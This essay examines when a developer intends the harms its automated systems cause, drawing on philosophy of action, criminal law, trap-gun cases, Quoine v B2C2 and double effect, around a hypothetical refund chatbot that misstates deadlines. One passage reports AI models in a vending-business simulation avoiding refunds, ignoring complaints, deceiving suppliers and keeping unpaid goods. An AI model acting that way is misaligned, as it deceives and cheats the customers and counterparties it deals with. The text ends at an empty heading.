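# When an automated process counts as its developer's intentional act

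## What does it mean to intend something a machine does?

Intention, in philosophy and in law, is a person's aim in acting. Courts use it to separate murder from lesser kinds of killing and fraud from honest mistakes, and philosophers use it to separate what a person did from what merely happened around them. Most of this thinking concerns people who act directly, and it does not fit automated processes well. A trap, a trading program or a chatbot may injure or mislead a stranger months after someone set it going, when nobody is deciding anything. The developer, who builds the system, makes choices at design time, but the harm happens at run time, when the system is working for a deployer, who put it into service, or a user, who gave it a task. The developer causes some of these harms intentionally, foresees others as side effects, and neither intends nor foresees the rest.

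Suppose a shop has a chatbot, the refund assistant, which handles one million refund chats a year. The company that built it also runs it. The assistant's one fault is that it tells customers their refund period has ended when they still have time to claim.

In version A, a programmer wrote the false statement into the software as a rule for every chat. In version B, nobody wrote it, but the company trained the assistant to reduce refund payments. Tests showed the false statement in 8% of chats, or 80,000 a year, and the company released the assistant anyway. In version C, the company trained the assistant for accuracy, and the error still turns up in 1 chat in 5,000, or 200 a year. A customer who gets the false statement cannot tell which version she is dealing with, because in all three she reads the same sentence and goes without the same forty dollars.

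### One event, several descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions as those for which the question "Why are you doing that?" can be answered with a reason for acting, rather than the cause of a twitch or a start. The question does not apply if the person replies "I was not aware I was doing that." But one action has many true descriptions, and a person may know what they are doing under one of them and not under another. A man sawing a plank knows that he is sawing, but he may not know that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. If he doesn't know it is Smith's, his single action is intentional as "sawing a plank" and unintentional as "sawing Smith's plank".

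Anscombe's best-known case is a man pumping drinking water into a house. He knows that somebody has poisoned the source and that the people in the house are political leaders engaged in mass murder. In *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, Julia French, Paul Blaschko and Justin Christy ask him why he is doing what he does, under several descriptions. Asked why he is poisoning those people, he answers that he wants to bring better men to power. Asked why he is tapping out a rhythm with the pump handle, he answers that he didn't realise he was. The same movement of his arm is intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second.

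Suppose we ask the company why it is telling customers that their time is up. In version A, it can answer that customers will then drop the claim. In version C, it can truthfully reply, at least at first, that it wasn't aware of doing so. In version B, it can't say that, because it has its own test results. It will probably describe what it did in another way, such as "reducing refund payments". That description is also true, but the company is still telling customers that their time is up. French, Blaschko and Christy make the same point with a military example, in which a "targeted elimination" with "collateral damage" is still a bombing that will kill innocent people.

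The American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, used descriptions to draw another distinction, between what a person does and what happens to them. If you spill your coffee on purpose, you act intentionally. If you spill it believing it is tea, spilling the coffee is still something you did, though not intentionally. If somebody jogs your hand, the spill is not your act. The mistaken spill is your act because you were intentionally emptying the cup, and Davidson requires only that an act be intentional under at least one description. In his example, a naval officer presses a button to call for tea but fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. Sinking the ship is the officer's act, but it would not be if a wave had thrown him against the button.

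Agency in this sense is easy to establish against a company that deliberately releases a chatbot. The argument will be about which descriptions of the release were intentional, and even a hand-written rule does not settle that. Suppose the programmer in version A had copied the deadline from an out-of-date policy page and believed it. He meant the assistant to state that deadline but not to state a false one, so he did not intentionally mislead customers, just as a man who deliberately spills a cup of coffee he thinks is tea does not intentionally spill coffee.

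### Ends, means, side effects and accidents

Results also differ in the role they played in the person's reasons for acting. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave a clear early account of this in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), using variations on the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel never thought of hitting the king, or saw no danger of it, the death was unintentional. If he aimed at the stag but saw that he was as likely to hit the king, the death was "obliquely" intentional. If he shot the king out of hatred, the death was directly intentional, and he wanted it for its own sake. If he shot the king in order to rob the body, the death was also directly intentional, but only as a means.

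Bentham decides between these by asking whether the prospect of the result was a link in the chain of motives that led the person to act. (His oblique intention is broader than the modern one. Lawyers now mostly keep the term for results that a person knows to be virtually certain, so Tyrrel's odds, which were about even, would usually be too low.) The false statement in version A is a means, because the company wants the money and would drop the rule if customers gave up their claims without it. It would be an end only if the programmer enjoyed misleading people for its own sake. In version C, the false statement is an accident as long as nobody suspects the error.

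Version B is harder because it involves both a chain of causes and Bentham's chain of motives. In the chain of causes, refund payments fell at least partly because customers believed a false deadline. In the chain of motives, the managers may have wanted the savings without caring how they arose. If so, the false statement helped to produce what they wanted but was not a reason for the release. People who think about double effect disagree about whether that is enough to make the false statement a side effect. Double effect is the doctrine that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at.

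Ordinary speech doesn't help much here, because a person can be said to do something intentionally without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a variant of the pump case in which a man is paid to pump water into a house, learns that the water is poisoned, and keeps pumping. According to the entry, he poisons the household intentionally, although he intended to pump and neither intended nor wanted their deaths. His position closely resembles that of the company in version B. But the entry gives no general rule. Foreseeing a consequence does not always make it intentional, and the concept's "vagaries are hard to map."

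Anscombe's example of a shopping list, which Thompson (1998) retells in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on her book, gives a more practical way to tell an aim from a forecast. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows, writing down what goes in. If the list and basket don't match, the shopper changes the basket and the detective changes the list. The rule in version A is like the shopper's list, because the company would have repaired the software if the false statement had gone missing from some chats. The 8% in version B looks more like an entry in the detective's notes, because if a later test had shown 5%, someone would have corrected the report. But if managers had seen the figure drop and refunds climb, and had ordered more training to bring the figure back up, it would have become a target, and the false statement would have become something they aimed at.

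### The ladder of mental states

The legal name for the state of mind that an offence requires is mens rea. The categories of mens rea that dominate American criminal law come from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, issued in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. The Code replaced many older terms, including some with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously" and "wickedly" (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*), with four states of mind, ranked from most to least blameworthy.

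A person acts with purpose when causing the result is their "conscious object". The company in version A acts with purpose because it wants customers to believe the false deadline. A person acts with knowledge when they are aware that the result is practically certain to follow. The company in version B knows that the assistant will mislead about 80,000 people in the coming year, whether or not the company wants this.

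Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. For example, the company might try the assistant on twenty chats, notice one false deadline, wonder whether there were many more, and release it without looking further. Negligence means failing to see such a risk when one should have, as when the company checks that the assistant is quick and polite but never tests whether it gets deadlines right. Both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so a company that tests sensibly and still misses something is not even negligent.

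That last possibility is realistic in version C. If the error appears in 1 chat in 5,000, a test of 1,000 chats has roughly an 82% chance of finding no errors. The company would need about 15,000 test chats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In version B, a test of 1,000 chats would find around eighty. So the company in version C may start out blameless and become more culpable without changing the software. A year of complaints could reveal the error its tests missed, and from then on it would be knowingly keeping a faulty assistant running.

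Three provisions of the Code matter for machines. First, proof of a higher mental state satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor who must prove recklessness can do so by proving purpose. Second, purpose still counts when it is conditional. This covers most software, since programmers generally write rules of the form "if a customer asks for a refund, reply with this". Third, the required mental state attaches to each element of an offence separately. The programmer who copied the wrong deadline wrote the words purposely but was perhaps only negligent about their being false.

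Not all philosophers accept the ladder as a measure of blame. Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, a student note in the *Yale Law Journal*, discusses a rival view, widespread among contemporary theorists, that a person's blame depends on how well their reasoning responds to reasons, as shown by their conduct. On that view, the certainty of the 80,000 in version B might matter less than how little weight the managers gave it.

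### Acting, intending and being liable

People who argue about automated harm often treat three questions as one: whether the developer acted, whether it intended the result, and whether it is liable, meaning that the law makes it pay or punishes it. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

Someone can intend an outcome without committing the act that causes it. Bentham imagines a man who means to run at another and knock him down, but a third person does it first. The first man intended the fall, but it was not his act. Likewise, if a manager plans to add the false rule next week and a vandal breaks into the system and adds it tonight, the manager has not misled tonight's customers. The Model Penal Code also requires a voluntary act for guilt, or a failure to act where the law imposes a duty. A reflex or a movement during sleep does not count as a voluntary act.

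The most common case is an act without intention, which may or may not create liability. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two rules of US law. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for physical harm from a defective product, such as a battery that catches fire, whether or not it intended the harm. Fraud requires intent, so a person who says something false but honestly believes it commits no fraud. The customer in version C has suffered no physical harm, so strict product liability is of little use to her, and a fraud claim fails for lack of intent. She may still get her forty dollars, because the shop promised refunds within a certain period and a debt under a contract does not depend on anyone's state of mind. An act can also be intentional without creating liability. A shop that deliberately refuses late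 claims owes nothing if its terms allow the refusal.

At the same workshop, one participant proposed avoiding the problem of intent by treating the AI system as an employee and its user as the employer, who is liable for an employee's wrongs without having intended them. Another objected that this only moves the problem to the employee's intention, which often determines whether there was a wrong. Cooper and colleagues expected no single answer, since the law uses intention in many different ways.

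### A written rule, a trained objective and a learned habit

How the false statement got into the assistant matters here because each route leaves a different record of what people chose. The simplest route is a written rule. The programmer writes a condition and a reply, the computer follows them, and anyone with access to the code can read the reply and find out who put it there.

A trained objective shapes a model's behaviour indirectly. The developer chooses a quantity, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to push that quantity up or down. Say that half of the customers who hear the truth go on to collect their forty dollars, but only one in ten of those who hear the false deadline do. A truthful chat then costs the company $20 on average and a false one $4. Training that rewards lower payments will favour the false sentence, though the developer never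 chose that sentence and the cost figure doesn't show which sentence is true. Cooper and colleagues note that the vocabulary can mislead here. In machine learning, an "objective" is a mathematical function used in training, while a "goal" is a looser word for what developers hope the model will do, which they cannot write directly in mathematics. An objective is therefore good evidence of what a developer measured, and weaker evidence of what it wanted.

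A learned habit is a pattern that the model picked up from its training data without anyone specifically rewarding it. Developers usually train a language model first on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and then on smaller sets chosen for the job. If the training text describes many shops with shorter refund periods, the assistant in version C may occasionally state their deadline instead of the right one. Nobody chose the error, but people chose the data, the tests and the safeguards, and a filter that compared every stated deadline with the shop's records might have caught all 200 mistakes.

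Companies also steer finished models with plain instructions, and the results can look very like version B. The research firm Andon Labs runs a simulation in which an AI model gets $500 and a vending machine and is told to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 out-earned its rivals partly by avoiding refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that its successor, Claude Opus 5, reached an average balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three of the newer models deceived their suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. The customers and suppliers were simulated, so nobody lost money.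 The person who typed the instruction had asked only for money, but after the first set of results, anyone who gives a model that instruction in a real shop has some idea of how it may behave.

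## Can a choice made in advance be the same act as what the machine later does?

Suppose a programmer writes the false deadline into version A of the refund assistant in March, and in November the assistant shows it to a customer, who loses forty dollars. The programmer meant to mislead customers in March, but may be asleep or working for somebody else when this customer sees the deadline, and nobody is deciding to mislead her then. Criminal lawyers find this awkward because a crime normally requires the act and the guilty state of mind to occur together.

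The gap between a choice and its effect is much older than software, and in simple cases it raises no difficulty. If a man poisons his wife's tea in the morning and she dies that night, he killed her by what he did in the morning. The legal scholars Finkelstein and Katz discuss this example in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats* (2008), along with a general rule from the legal philosopher Michael Moore. Moore would have a court search all of history, from the big bang to the heat death of the universe, for one moment at which the defendant, with the state of mind that the offence requires, does a voluntary act that causes the harm. If there is such a moment, the defendant is liable unless he has a defence.

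For version A, the relevant act is the programmer putting the rule into service in March. The programmer's state of mind in November makes no difference, even if they regret the rule or have forgotten it by then. For version C, the release does not qualify, because nobody knew of the error then. A court would have to look at a later act, such as the company renewing the service after the complaints came in. Simply leaving the assistant running fits Moore's requirement of a voluntary act less easily.

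### People who turn themselves into machines

The hardest test of Moore's rule comes from people who arrange to be irresponsible at the moment of the crime. A man who wants to kill an enemy and have an excuse drinks until he can't control himself. Another has a hypnotist put him into a trance in which he will murder his wife. In an example from Finkelstein and Katz, a burglar arranges for a cannon to fire him through the window of a jewellery store. German scholars call this the problem of the *actio libera in causa*, roughly "an action free in its cause". Each of these men has turned himself into an automatic process and let it run. On Moore's rule the drinker is guilty of murder because he was sober and had the intent when he picked up the glass, and after that he was only a "bullet in flight".

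Finkelstein and Katz find the rule sensible but see two serious difficulties. One is that some crimes consist in doing a particular thing oneself. Burglary, for example, means entering a building in order to commit a crime there. A man who visits a hypnotist is responsible for what he does, but he isn't entering a building. When he does enter the building, he is in a trance and no longer responsible, so the act and the state of mind never coincide. Moore answers that these verbs have broader meanings than they seem to. If we can kill by causing death, he argues, we can take a thing by causing it to move. Finkelstein and Katz accept this for killing, which people can do in many ways, but they think it strains the meaning of "entering". The criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish called such crimes "nonproxyable" because nobody can commit them through someone else.

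The answer therefore depends a lot on the verb used to describe the act. People mislead each other by letter, road sign and recorded message, so it is quite natural to say that a programmer misled a customer in November through a choice made in March. It would be much odder to say that a programmer in one city was driving a car in another.

The other difficulty is causation. If the drinker had stayed sober, his victim would be alive, but lawyers usually also require a "proximate" cause, one connected closely enough to the result for the law to hold someone responsible for it. Most people who get drunk kill nobody, so it is doubtful that the whisky was a proximate cause of the death. A written rule produces its result far more reliably than whisky does, since version A gives the false deadline in every chat. The objection gets stronger as more people, data and events come between the developer's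 choice and the harm.

### Programmers of cars and weapons

Many such things come between the programmer and the harm in the cases the legal scholar Marta Bo studies. In 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had allegedly been streaming television on a mobile device, and dropped their investigation of Uber. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo treats this response as typical of a tendency to focus on users and overlook programmers.

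Whether a programmer can commit the crime depends partly on how the law defines it. Manslaughter and negligent homicide are defined by their result, a death, which a programmer can cause from a distance. In war, the definition varies with the treaty. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an unlawful attack on civilians must cause death or serious injury. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, the crime is "directing" an attack against civilians, whether or not anyone dies. Bo argues that the difference matters little here, because a causal gap always separates the programmer from what an AI system does, and the question is always whether we can bridge it. That doesn't quite answer the burglary objection, which concerned the meaning of a verb rather than distance. But "directing" describes a programmer's act more easily than "entering" does, since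 commanders routinely direct attacks that other people carry out.

Bo argues that a programmer causes a later harm, for the purposes of criminal law, if it came from a risk that they could have foreseen and that their job obliged them to prevent. So a programmer may have to answer for a crash that results from a badly designed algorithm. If the algorithm was sound but other people mislabelled the training images, the programmer arguably could not have foreseen the mistake. If an enemy jams a weapon's signals, the programmer's responsibility depends on whether they could have expected that kind of attack and protected the weapon against it. Bo also thinks a programmer's control starts during design and continues into use, particularly with weapons, whose programmers may have to change the target settings during an operation.

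Bo's approach makes it easier to hold programmers responsible, but it mixes causation with state of mind, which Moore treats as separate requirements. If causing a harm includes being able to foresee it, then proving that a programmer caused a death gives some evidence of fault but none that they aimed at it. Bo says the law clearly covers someone who intentionally programs a car or weapon to commit a crime. Bo expects the difficult cases to be unintended ones, where prosecutors have to rely on recklessness or negligence, and negligence is not enough for war crimes.

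### Guns that fire by themselves

Judges have dealt with one kind of automated harm for about two hundred years. In the 1828 English case *Bird v Holbrook*, Holbrook had set a spring gun, which fires when somebody trips a wire, in the walled garden where he grew valuable tulips, after thieves had robbed it. He put up no warning. Bird, a young man trying to catch a neighbour's escaped peahen, climbed the wall, and the gun shot him in the leg. The court made Holbrook pay damages. One judge said that if Holbrook had been present, he could not even have arrested Bird, and that nobody may do indirectly what he may not do directly.

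*Katko v Briney*, which the Supreme Court of Iowa decided in 1971, concerned an empty farmhouse that intruders had broken into repeatedly. Edward Briney wired a shotgun to a bedroom door. He first aimed it at stomach height, but lowered it to the legs at his wife's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who had come to take old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door and lost part of his leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the court upheld the award even though he was there to steal.

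Briney did not know who would open the door, or whether anyone would. But the gun did what he had set it to do, and it made no difference that he wasn't there when it went off. In the Model Penal Code's terms, his purpose was conditional, like the programmer's rule in version A. The wrongful act was setting the gun, which he did consciously and in person.

Cases like these support the rule that a device may use only as much force as its owner could lawfully use if present. In *People v Ceballos*, a 1974 case in the Supreme Court of California, Don Ceballos had rigged a pistol to fire at anyone who opened his garage, and it hit a sixteen-year-old boy in the face. Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar if he had been there. The court refused to let the rule excuse him from criminal liability. An owner who is present may see that he is facing two teenagers without guns and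 hold his fire, but a mechanical device can't, and it might shoot a firefighter. The court added that the rule wouldn't have excused Ceballos anyway, because the break-in threatened nobody's life.

### A fence or a blow?

The trap-gun rule assumes that setting the device is morally the same as striking the blow. But setting it could also be seen as similar to putting spikes on a wall, which isn't attacking anybody, even if a burglar later falls on the spikes.

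Larry Alexander's *The Doomsday Machine* (1980) defends automatic punishment by comparing it with protecting property from burglars. He imagines a satellite that detects every crime, checks that the offender knew what he was doing and had no excuse, and disintegrates him on the spot, whether he has committed murder or deliberately overstayed at a parking meter. Everybody knows about the satellite, and nobody can stop it once it has detected a crime. In the burglary case, a burglar with a weak heart telephones a householder and asks him to leave his valuables in plain sight, because the strain of searching for them might be fatal. The householder hides them on the top shelf of a closet, goes out, and comes home to find the burglar dead. Alexander expects most people to agree that the householder did nothing wrong, and that the owner of a castle need not drain his moat for a burglar who can't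 swim. He finds no relevant difference between these cases and the satellite, provided that the person who dies was doing wrong and had fair warning.

Alexander then takes the argument a step further. A sheriff wants to clear five hundred sunbathers off the courthouse lawn. If he may put an automatic machine gun on the roof, give them five minutes' warning and leave, then Alexander thinks it would seem to follow that he may also fire the gun himself. The judges in the trap-gun cases reasoned from the same equivalence in the other direction: Holbrook could not have shot Bird, so he could not set a gun to do it. The equivalence can't decide between them. Anyone who is more certain that it is wrong to machine-gun sunbathers than that it is right to leave them to an automatic gun will side with the judges. (Alexander's conditions wouldn't have helped Holbrook in any case, because he gave no warning.)

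In 1985 the philosopher Warren Quinn defended a more restrained version, which Farrell describes and criticises in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990). In Quinn's example, a device punishes anyone who attacks its owner. The penalties stay within reasonable limits, nobody can switch the device off for a fixed period, and the owner tells everyone about it. Installing it hurts nobody and makes innocent people safer. It makes harm more likely for people who attack the owner, but they have no right to attack him and can stay safe by leaving him alone. Quinn argued that if installing the device is permissible, then so is making an ordinary threat and carrying it out by hand, because the same right of self-protection covers both.

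Farrell objects that installing the device is a single act, and once it is done there is nothing left to justify. Making a threat and carrying it out are two acts, and the justification for the threat may no longer hold by the time of the punishment. Farrell imagines two people alone on a desert island. One threatens to kill the other if he attacks. The other attacks anyway, fails, and then has such a complete change of heart that he will never be dangerous again. A device would still kill the attacker, and installing it may still have been right. But a person who killed him at that point could no longer claim to be acting in self-protection.

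Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, disputes a different step, Quinn's claim that we may not punish an attacker solely to deter other people because that would use him as a tool. Otsuka argues that the right of self-protection allows such punishment. If so, a punishment can sometimes be justified by the safety it will bring, without relying on the justification for an earlier threat or device. That wouldn't help the person on Farrell's island, where there is nobody else to deter.

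Finkelstein and Katz doubt this distinction between one act and two. A man who resolves to carry out his threat and refuses to reconsider is nearly as automatic as a spring gun. They suggest judging the whole plan first and applying that verdict to its parts. If threatening a thief and then shooting him is justified as a whole, the shooting is permissible even though it would be wrong on its own. The same reasoning applies to a man who drinks in order to kill. What he does when drunk may be excusable on its own, but he loses that excuse because the act was part of a wicked plan. They draw on the German scholar Joachim Hruschka, who argued that we have a secondary duty not to create the situations that would later excuse us.

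The plan has to be proportionate to what it protects. Nobody may threaten a nuclear strike to keep people off a lawn, and a man who starves himself until he has to steal a loaf of bread should perhaps keep his defence. Finkelstein and Katz admit that these limits need much more work. They claim only that rejecting the view has serious drawbacks, not that they have proved it.

For a developer, judging the plan as a whole removes much of the puzzle. Nobody has to intend the false sentence in November, because it is a step in a plan that somebody made in March. This doesn't help with version C, where nobody planned the false sentence. The comparison between a determined man and a spring gun also overlooks a difference that the judges in *Ceballos* noticed, which is that the man can still stop, however determined he is.

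Alexander imagines a castle owner who comes home to find a trespasser in the moat among crocodiles, which the owner could call off with a whistle. Alexander leaves open whether the owner has to call them off. The company in version A is in much the same position, since it can read its complaints and switch the assistant off whenever it likes. We therefore also need to know what the company learned between March and November.

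### The programmer's mind in *Quoine v B2C2*

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) deals with the interval between a programmer's choice and the machine's later act. B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost single-handedly. The software based its prices on other traders' orders. Boonen gave it a fallback price for selling ether, 10 bitcoin each, to use when there were too few orders to set a price. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

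Quoine ran the exchange and placed most of the orders on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to the program that placed its own orders. Over the next six days the supply of orders dwindled. As a result, on 19 April the exchange's system treated two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was Boonen's fallback price. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin.

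Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine relied mainly on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a contract may fail if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. But the trades had gone through around midnight without any human involvement, so it was unclear who at B2C2 could have known of a mistake.

The trial judge compared the software with a kitchen blender. To learn what someone intended by running a blender, we ask the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on. But the person who switches on trading software may not know what it will do, so the judge considered the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, when he wrote the relevant part. Boonen had known that the supply of orders might run out and that his fallback price would then appear on the exchange. He thought it unlikely that anyone would buy at that price,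 and he had chosen it mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The judge found this opportunistic but not sinister.

Four of the five appeal judges agreed that the programmer's state of mind was what mattered, but they lengthened the relevant period. They said a court should look at what the programmer, or the person running the program, knew from the time of programming until the contract was made. Otherwise someone could write a program innocently, find out later that it was profiting from other people's errors, and leave it running to profit more. The judges asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the offer, and whether the programmer was acting to take advantage of that mistake.

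Some commentators had complained that this requires the programmer to foresee a mistake that nobody has made yet. The majority answered that it is enough to foresee the kind of mistake. Boonen hadn't done even that, so B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. His lack of foresight was a second reason for the result, since the majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the contract.

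The longer period is a good answer to the timing puzzle when a developer learns something after release. The programmer who copied the refund deadline from an out-of-date policy page was innocent in March, but if he discovers the error in June and leaves it alone because refunds are down, his state of mind in June counts. However, the words "only ever" make the test very strict, because a programmer who expected nine out of ten buyers to be mistaken and the tenth to be merely desperate could say that he didn't meet it.

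The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. At 6.15 on the morning after them, Boonen had sent Quoine an urgent message about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority considered the message irrelevant because it came after the contracts. If anything, they thought, it suggested that he had not been waiting to exploit such an event. Mance thought it showed that any trader would have seen the error at once. He objected that the trial judge's approach, which the majority largely kept, assessed the trades in the abstract and in advance, ignoring the market conditions at the time. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and preferred to ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought.

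Like the judges in the trap-gun cases, Mance imagined a person present. The majority called this "wholly artificial" because the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm and had given up the chance of a last look. That objection is fair for professional traders, who knew that nobody would be watching, but much weaker for Bird, who had agreed to nothing when he climbed the wall, or for a customer who opens a chat window to ask for forty dollars.

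All this reasoning depends on the software being deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Because Boonen's program could do only what he had written, the Singapore Court of Appeal could trace the price back to his choice. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". If a developer trained a system without writing its answers, as in versions B and C, there may be no line of code to trace an answer to.

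### A letter without a decision

None of the judges in *Quoine* doubted that two programs could make a contract with no person involved at the time, but an Australian court was less willing to find that a computer-generated letter expressed a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a man who owed tax and interest received a letter from the Australian Taxation Office asking for a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it said included the interest. He paid it, but the Tax Office later told him that he still owed interest. An official had entered some details into a template system, which generated the letter, and had never meant to waive that interest.

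The Full Federal Court sided with the Tax Office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. Here there was a letter, but nobody had reached the conclusion in it. Moore's search for a single moment would fail too, because whoever wrote the template presumably chose the words about interest without Mr Pintarich in mind, and the official who was thinking about Mr Pintarich was not thinking about those words.

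Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He pointed out that complex decisions made without any human mental process were quickly becoming ordinary, and he thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up. Otherwise an agency could send a clear letter, accept the money and then disown the letter. Under the majority's view, a person whom a computer wrongly turns down might also have nothing to challenge in court, because much of Australian judicial review applies only to a "decision". Some Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating the computer's output as an official's decision.

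## How does double effect separate what is designed from what is only foreseen?

Nobody at the Australian Taxation Office chose what Mr Pintarich's letter told him about interest. The company behind version B of the refund assistant did make a choice, because its managers released the assistant knowing that it gave a false deadline in 8% of chats. It is unclear whether the false deadline was a designed outcome, which the company aimed at as an end or a means, or an incidental outcome, which came from the design without anybody aiming at it. Double effect is an old attempt to make that distinction, and most of its examples come from medicine and war.

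### Four conditions and two bombers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, in his discussion of self-defence. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save their own life. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, such as saving yourself and killing your attacker, and that you may intend only the saving. He added that the act becomes unlawful if you use more force than you need.

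Later Catholic writers turned this into a list of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, a person may do something they expect to have both a good and a bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, they intend only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and they have a serious enough reason to allow the bad one. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that they must also try to keep the harm small, even if this means accepting some loss or more risk themselves.

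The usual illustration compares two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will kill civilians nearby. Even if both raids are certain to kill the same number of people, defenders of double effect think the tactical raid may be permissible but the terror raid is not, because only the terror bomber needs the civilians to die.

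Some side effects are still unacceptable. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she doesn't want the patient to die. Some intended harms are also permissible, such as amputating a leg to save a life. In a milder, secular version of the doctrine, a reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing the same harm as a means.

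Version B fails the test of a serious enough reason, whatever the managers were aiming at. On the figures given earlier, each false deadline saves the company an average of $16 at customers' expense, which comes to $1.28 million a year over 80,000 chats. The company could also have avoided the harm cheaply by checking each deadline against its own records.

So the release was wrong, but it doesn't follow that the company intended to mislead anyone. Mangan's condition about means could concern either the chain of causes or Bentham's chain of motives, and version B clearly fails it only if it concerns the chain of causes. A manager who didn't know that the savings came from customers' false beliefs was not using those beliefs as a means.

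Comparing version A with version B can't show what intention adds, because A misleads all million customers and B misleads 80,000. Di Nucci makes a similar complaint about the bombers in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*. The standard story doesn't specify whether the two raids take place in otherwise identical circumstances, and if they don't, those differences may explain why we judge the pilots differently. A fairer comparison is between two managers, Clara and Martin, who work at different companies and release identical assistants with the same 8% error. Training to reduce refund payments has taught both assistants to spot fraudulent claims and also to give the false deadline. Clara wants the money that the false deadline brings in. Martin wants to stop the fraud, and accepts the false deadline as a side effect that stopping the fraud justifies.

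### Would the team put it back?

The philosopher Michael Bratman worked out how to tell people like Clara and Martin apart. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces his example of a Terror Bomber who bombs a school and a Strategic Bomber who bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school. Bratman was less interested in the morality of this than in the everyday psychology behind it. He thought that an intention plays three roles in a person's planning that a mere expectation does not.

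Someone who intends a result looks for ways to bring it about. Terror Bomber has to work out when the children will be in class and which bomb to use, a problem Strategic Bomber doesn't have. Similarly, Clara's engineers might discuss how to word the deadline so that customers won't check their receipts, a question that would never come up in Martin's team.

An intention also rules out plans that conflict with it. Suppose moving some troops would help the war effort but prompt the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has a reason to reject the move because it would spoil his plan, but Strategic Bomber has no such reason. The two managers face a similar choice when someone proposes connecting the assistant to the shop's order records, which would make chats faster but also correct every deadline. Clara turns it down because refunds would rise. Martin might turn it down because it is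 expensive, but not because customers would hear the truth.

Finally, a person who intends a result keeps track of it and adjusts if it fails to occur, like Anscombe's shopper correcting the basket. If the children move to another building, Terror Bomber changes his target. If a routine software update removes the false deadline, Clara will have the assistant retuned until the deadline comes back. If an update removes the side effect of Martin's system, he will check that the system still catches fraud and leave it alone. American courts ask a similar question in discrimination cases when they consider whether officials acted "because of" a harmful effect or merely "in spite of" it.

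Real managers may be harder to classify. Priya, at a third company, looks only at total refund payments. When they rise, she orders more training, and the training brings back the false deadline because that is the easiest way to cut payments. She would be just as happy with an honest method. By Bratman's criteria, she intends lower payments but not the false deadline. But if this happens twice, an engineer explains to her that the training works by bringing back the false deadline, and she orders it a third time because it works, then the false deadline has become her means of cutting payments.

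Priya's case also shows that the marks are harder to apply in practice when a developer uses machine learning. Terror Bomber has to search for a method and correct his own mistakes, and he may leave maps and orders behind. Priya's training procedure does the searching and correcting for her. An investigator might find only an instruction to reduce payments and a graph of the results, whereas Clara's team would have left discussions about wording.

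A person can also do something intentionally without having intended exactly that. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman describes someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, who knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets. He tries for both and hits one. Bratman argues that he hit it intentionally, because he was trying to, but that he can't sensibly have intended to hit each target when he knew he couldn't hit both. A company that trains ten rival assistants, meaning to keep whichever pays out least, is in a similar position. It may not have planned on any particular one, but that is a weak defence if it knows how the winner gets its results and keeps it for that reason.

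### The bomber who only needs them to look dead

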